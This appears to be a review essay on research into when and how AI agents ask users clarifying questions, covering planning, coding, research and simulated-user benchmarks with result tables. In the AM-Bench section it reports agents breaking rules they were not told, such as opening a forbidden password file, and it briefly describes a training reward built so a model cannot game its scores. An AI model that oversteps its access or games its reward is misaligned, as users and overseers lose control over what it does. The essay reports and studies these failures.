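Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to remove the stray spaces from the PDFs that a documentation tool produces. The agent doesn't know which version of the tool the programmer uses or which piece of text triggers the fault. It may be able to find these missing facts by inspecting the files, or the programmer can look them up. The agent is also missing a preference that only the programmer can supply. One possible repair might change the look of every old document, and nothing in the files shows whether the programmer would mind.

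Planning requests can also leave out both constraints and preferences. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe a dispatcher who asks for the day's delivery routes but doesn't mention that one driver must be back by 10:00, which rules out any route that keeps this driver out until noon. The dispatcher may also want to share the unpopular routes fairly among drivers, and an agent told only to minimise distance won't know this.

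Researchers mostly test agents on missing facts, because a computer can check whether a plan works or a program passes its tests. *Receiver-Conditioned Clarification for Multi-Agent Food Assistance* (2026) separates questions about missing information from requests to accept a changed plan. More facts won't help someone whose budget rules out every meal that could arrive on time, so the agent should ask whether they would rather pay more or wait longer.

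People also leave things out because they can't yet put them into words. In 1968, the information scientist Robert Taylor described how library users arrive at a question. They start with a vague sense that something is missing, form a rough description of it in their minds, and turn that into a definite question. Then they adapt the question to what they think the library can answer. The librarian hears only this last version and has to work out the original need from it.

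*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* by Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) cites Taylor's account and looks for the same problem in requests to deep research agents, which search for documents and write long reports with citations. The team collected three junior researchers' conversations with one such agent over two weeks. In 203 cases, someone rewrote a question after reading the agent's answer, and in 176 of these the final version added information missing from the first. Of the 176 first versions, 45% left out the scope, such as a place or period, 37% a precise technical term, and 33% a preference about the answer, such as what to compare.

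Some of these people may not have known the missing details when they first asked. They had read an answer before they rewrote the question, and may have learned the technical term or formed the preference from it. A clarifying question at the start would not have revealed details they didn't yet know.

### Ask2Decide: planning with facts missing

Tang and colleagues built a set of 43 planning tasks, called Ask2Decide, to test whether agents ask about the facts that matter. The tasks include routing vehicles, rostering nurses and blending sweets. Each one works like this:

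1. An operator, played by a person or a language model, gives the agent a goal. The agent also has the organisation's records, such as distances and vehicle capacities.
2. The operator holds a few facts that are missing from the records, for example that a road has closed.
3. The agent asks questions, runs optimisation software and submits a plan. The operator can send at most 15 messages.
4. A program checks the plan against all the facts. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent can revise it up to twice.

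Operators answer only questions about a specific object, such as one vehicle. Otherwise the agent could collect every fact by asking "Any other constraints?"

The researchers calculate how much each missing fact matters. They first give every plan a loss, which is the fraction by which it falls short of the best possible plan. A plan that can't be carried out has a loss of 1. The cost of not knowing a fact, called its regret, is then:

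regret = the lowest worst-case loss of any plan, when the agent doesn't know whether the fact is true

Suppose a 100-kilometre route is best if the driver can return at any time, but impossible if the driver must be back by 10:00. A 120-kilometre route works either way. Choosing the short route without asking risks a loss of 1, while choosing the long one risks only 0.2 (20 extra kilometres out of 100), so the regret is 0.2. Regret here is a worst-case version of the value of information. If the same plan is best whatever the answer, the regret is zero and the question isn't worth asking.

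A fact can change the result without being worth asking about. In the sweet-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same. The value of a question also depends on what the agent already knows, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of important questions. In a ride-sharing task, not knowing about a 25-minute limit on each ride causes no regret for an agent that knows only the records, but a regret of 0.14 for one that knows all the other facts.

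Many of the facts that matter have a lookalike that doesn't. One vehicle's early return time might change the best plan, for example, while another vehicle's makes no difference. An agent that asks about everything will discover both kinds equally often. These are the results with a simulated operator:

| Model | Questions per task | Impossible first plans | Facts that mattered, discovered | Lookalikes discovered | Impossible final plans |
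|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% | 58% |

When the models received every fact at the start, only 5% to 28% of their first plans were impossible. Most of the failures therefore came from missing information rather than poor planning.

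The three models that regularly asked questions discovered the facts that mattered only slightly more often than the lookalikes. Even that small difference is uncertain because the margins of error overlap. For GPT-6.1 Sol, they run from 42% to 63% for facts that mattered and from 30% to 53% for lookalikes. On 17 of the larger tasks, the difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions per task but discovered 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the lookalikes.

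Letting an agent revise its plans hides poor questioning. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet its share of impossible plans fell from 98% to 58% after it revised the rejected ones. An agent can learn from a rejection that something is wrong, and often which part of the plan. Tang and colleagues therefore judge questioning by the first plan alone. That makes sense when a plan can't be changed later, as when a dispatcher's drivers have already left, but many users would happily correct a draft.

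The ban on general questions makes the test harder than many real conversations. Doctors in the Los Angeles and Pennsylvania study uncovered most of their patients' unmentioned concerns by asking whether there was "something else". A dispatcher who hears "Is anything different today?" might well mention the early return. The researchers also didn't test human planners, so it's unclear how well people would choose questions under the same rule.

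The test shows little about preferences because only 9% of the missing items changed what the plan should aim for, and some of those were price changes, which are facts, not preferences.

### CLARITI: fewer questions about software

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tried to teach a small language model to ask better questions about software bugs. They had GPT-5 remove some of the information from real bug reports, and a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Details of the error, such as the message the program printed, were most strongly linked with success, followed by guidance on how to write the fix, although the margins of error overlapped.

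Their model, CLARITI, has 8 billion parameters. It learned from example questions, then from a reward with four equally weighted parts:

- **New information:** the share of its questions that the report doesn't already answer.
- **Variety:** the share that aren't stock questions or near-copies of one another.
- **Answerability:** the share that the complete report answers.
- **Relevance:** how strongly the kind of information it asks about is linked with success.

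The parts come in this order because a model could cheat on the later ones. For example, it could get a perfect answerability score by asking the user to repeat what the report says. A set of questions that fails one part gets no credit for later parts.

Answerable questions are usually about something the user can see or do. "Which Python version?" is easy to answer, but few users could describe the order in which a program's internal components run. For a real fault that put stray spaces in PDFs, CLARITI asked for screenshots, an example that reproduced the problem and the software versions. GPT-5 also asked for the intermediate file behind the PDF, and asked whether its spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting program, which someone reporting a fault is unlikely to know.

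The researchers compared question-writers on 250 incomplete reports, with the same coding agent doing the repairs:

| Who wrote the questions | Questions per report | Answerable | Faults repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | – | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 34% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 37% | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 37% | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | – | 41.6% |

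CLARITI repaired about as many faults as GPT-5, with a difference of only three, while asking 41% fewer questions. Its questions recovered about three-quarters of the success lost to the missing information. About one of its three questions per report could be answered, compared with nearly two of GPT-5's five, so it also needed fewer answers. Of CLARITI's questions, 26% were about details of the error, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

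As the number of questions grew, success levelled off and sometimes fell, and a smaller share of them could be answered. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that useless exchanges add distracting material to the coding agent's instructions. When they trained a version without the answerability reward, the agent repaired 24.4% of faults, barely more than with no questions.

However, distraction can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5 nano asked twice as many questions as that version, and an equally small share of them were answerable, yet the agent repaired more faults with its help. The weaker version may also have asked about less useful details.

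The definition of "answerable" is also narrow, because GPT-5 played the user and could draw only on the full report. A real user could run a command and paste in a result that the report didn't include, or might have forgotten details that it did. On one report, CLARITI asked nothing, while GPT-5 asked only questions that the simulated user couldn't answer. Asking nothing saved effort in that case, but a real user might have known something useful.

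### Long tasks and newer models

Long tasks raise the cost of both asking and guessing, because a question can stop hours of work and a wrong guess can waste them. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed information from tasks that take dozens or hundreds of steps. They describe four kinds of gap:

- **Goal:** "Write the summary" doesn't specify for whom or how long.
- **Constraint:** "Book a reasonable flight" doesn't give a budget.
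- **Input:** "Use the latest dataset" doesn't identify the dataset.
- **Context:** "Send the report to the team" doesn't identify the team.

Researchers took a set of tasks that leading models had already completed and removed two pieces of information. Claude Opus 4.5 then succeeded at 39% of the tasks, or 81% when it could ask a simulated user questions, counting a task as a success if at least one of three attempts worked. GPT-5.2 tended to ask too much and Gemini models too little. Vague wording could be more dangerous than an obvious gap, because an agent told to use "the file" may confidently pick the wrong one, while an agent told nothing about a file may notice that it needs to ask.

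Agents may also fail to notice a missing rule because they can keep working without it. *AM-Bench* by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) covers 20,160 runs of five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The share of tasks the agents finished fell by 57 percentage points when the goal was vague or missing. When a rule was vague or missing instead, they finished almost as many tasks as before, but the share of runs that kept to all the rules fell by 73 points. For example, an agent might set up a folder correctly but also open a password file it was not supposed to open.

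Because nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, the researchers estimated the benefit of an answer by replacing each run in which an agent asked something with the results of runs that had full information. By that estimate, answers would let agents finish much of the work they had left undone, but most of the rule violations would remain. An agent without a goal gets stuck and has a reason to ask, while one that doesn't know about a rule can keep working. Users may therefore need to state their prohibitions without waiting to be asked.

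Some of the newest models still stop asking too early. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) based 100 tasks on real freelance software jobs, each worth at least $4,000. An agent could question a simulated client without limit, then had to build the software without further contact. GPT-6 Astra's software passed every test on 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5's on 63% and Claude Fable 5.1's on 60%.

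Two of the nine models were tested both with and without questions, and both did much better with them. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on 6% of jobs without asking anything, 49% after questioning the client and 75% when it received the complete requirements. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. Across all nine models, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, on average, by the time the agent stopped asking.

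These agents were told to ask questions, but most agents rarely ask when the decision is left to them. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of simulated user. Only GPT-6 Astra (23%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (12%) asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of information tasks. Of all 609 questions the models asked, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already said, and the rest had nothing to do with the user's requirements.

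Deep research agents also usually guess. Wen and colleagues removed details from complete research questions and gave the incomplete versions to three agents, including one built on GPT-5.4. The agents often failed to notice that something was missing, and when they did notice, they often carried on without asking. Their searches drew less on the user's words and more on what the model had learned in training. Removing even one important detail could make the reports answer the original question significantly less well, but their citations were about as accurate as before. A user who checks the citations could therefore find them accurate and miss that the report answers a different question.

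### Teaching a model when to ask

An agent can be unsure what the user wants or unsure what to do next, and only the first calls for a question to the user. For example, a user may ask for a shirt without giving a size, or may describe the shirt fully when the shop has 50 that match. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent score its doubt about the request separately from its confidence in its next action. The agent asks the user only when its doubt about the request passes a set level.

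Half of the test tasks had something missing. Agents based on GPT-5.1 and four other models were better at deciding when to ask with the two scores than with a single confidence score. The method only requires changing the agent's instructions, so it works with commercial models that outsiders can't retrain.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, retrained a model instead. One of their examples is a question about a company's tax losses, asked about a table that covers both 2018 and 2019. Their training method, CIGAsk, rewards each clarifying question by how much the user's reply helps a fixed copy of the model to predict the right answer:

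reward = 0.3 × ln(P(right answer with the reply) / P(right answer without it))

If the reply raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 60%, the reward is 0.3 × ln 3, or about 0.33. The model also gains 0.3 points for asking when a request is ambiguous. It loses 0.3 points for not asking when the request is ambiguous or for asking when it is clear.

After training, a model with 7 billion parameters asked clarifying questions on about 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. This was a large improvement over the same model before training, which asked on about 33% of ambiguous requests and 41% of clear ones when instructed to decide for itself whether to ask. But only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so out of every 100 requests, the trained model would ask a useful question on roughly 14 and a needless one on 22. About 60% of its interruptions would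 therefore be needless.

Whether that is too many depends on the job. A needless question about a financial table wastes a few seconds, but a wrong figure could do much more harm. The reward penalises both mistakes equally, so a company would have to adjust it for its own users.

### Asking at the start or during the work

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of timing by removing information from tasks and giving it back at set points. The agents couldn't ask for the information. It arrived in a message partway through the task, such as a user's note that the file should be in a different format. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. "Goal" means that the agent lacked the purpose of the task, and "input" means that it lacked a source, such as which file to use.

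| When the information arrived | Tool tasks: goal | Tool tasks: input | Code repair: goal | Code repair: input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the request | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

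On the tool tasks, an agent that was missing the goal needed to be told it almost immediately. An agent that misunderstands the goal does all its work for the wrong purpose, while one that lacks a file can do other useful work first and may find the file itself.

Gulati and colleagues say that information arriving after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never receiving it, but their figures mostly contradict this. In code repair, even information that arrived after 90% of the work was much better than none. The clearest support for their claim is a fall from 33% to 25% for missing inputs on tool tasks, a difference of about two of the 28 task-model pairings. Some code-repair tasks took so few steps that the different arrival times coincided, which weakens those results too.

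When agents could decide for themselves whether and when to ask questions, those that asked did so too late for questions about goals to be useful. Each model ran 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of them, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The experiment didn't include newer models, which may time their questions better.

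Letting an agent ask questions throughout the work can also lead to worse results. On their freelance software jobs, Li and colleagues compared agents that had to finish asking questions before writing any code with agents that could alternate between asking and coding. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on 49% of jobs when it asked first and 26% when it could ask throughout. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 39% and 13%. The agents that could ask throughout also understood the requirements less well at the end.

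The researchers suggest that these agents confused their old assumptions with the client's later answers. The agents may also have started coding before they knew enough because they could always ask later. Both models were among the weaker ones tested, and better models might cope with interruptions more easily.

Real clients don't state all their requirements at the start. Li and colleagues examined the original conversations between clients and freelancers. On average, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came up later. The simulated clients, by contrast, had a complete and fixed list from the start.

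An agent should ask about the goal first, but it can't expect one round of questions to settle every preference. In Kim and colleagues' study, people who looked at AI-generated screens asked for changes they said they wouldn't have thought of otherwise. Showing the user an early draft may help by bringing out preferences that a question can't, as long as the agent then updates its plan as well as its code.

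### When a program plays the user

A language model played the user in most of these experiments, because real conversations are slow and expensive. To see what difference this makes, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions, covering 22 of their planning tasks. After an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would correct it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated operator. People often said only that the plan was wrong, while the simulated operator also explained why.

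An agent tested only on the simulated operator may therefore seem better at recovering from mistakes than it is. In this study, though, the effect on the final plans was small, with about 8% impossible when the agent worked with people and 6% when it worked with the simulated operator. People's first answers may even have been more helpful, since 33% of first plans were impossible with people, compared with 49% with the simulated operator.

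The researchers then built a second simulated operator that copies people's habits, such as short answers and unexplained rejections, and used it for the main comparison of models. It leaves out the correcting fact in 48% of replies after a wrong plan. Even the people they copied were unusually well prepared. They had every missing fact in front of them and could get hints about which one a question concerned, while a real dispatcher might forget the driver's early return.

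Larger studies have found similar differences. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave too much information at once and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake. On a 100-point scale of similarity to human users, the best simulated user scored 76, while groups of people compared with one another scored 93. More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically.

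The choice of simulated user can also change an agent's measured success rate. *Lost in Simulation* by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested one shopping agent with four simulated users, and its success rate ranged from 67% to 76%. On tasks where the agent had a 60% success rate with a simulated user, it succeeded in 39% of attempts with real American users. It also succeeded in 31% of attempts with real users at tasks where it had failed all five times with the simulated user. Part of that second difference is probably luck, because the researchers picked those tasks based on the five failures.

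The agent succeeded in 51% of attempts by speakers of Standard American English and 39% of attempts by speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference the average doesn't show. The simulated user also predicted results less accurately for the second group, so a company that relied on it could overlook the people its agent serves worst.

Simulated users make factual mistakes too. In the freelance software tests, another model checked the simulated client's replies before the agent saw them. The published figures imply that at least 7% of the replies were wrong before this check, even though the client had the complete requirements. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that were not in the task, and 9% contradicted it.

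Preferences are harder still to simulate, because there may be no list of correct answers. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, collected 78 real design comparisons in which 2,073 people had chosen between options such as page layouts. GPT-4.1, simulating the same audiences, picked the same favourite as the real participants in 53% of the comparisons. GPT-5.2 did so in 65%, but was not clearly better on most other measures. A simulated dispatcher with the right notes can answer factual questions, such as when a van is due back, but testing whether an agent asks good questions about taste requires real people to answer them.
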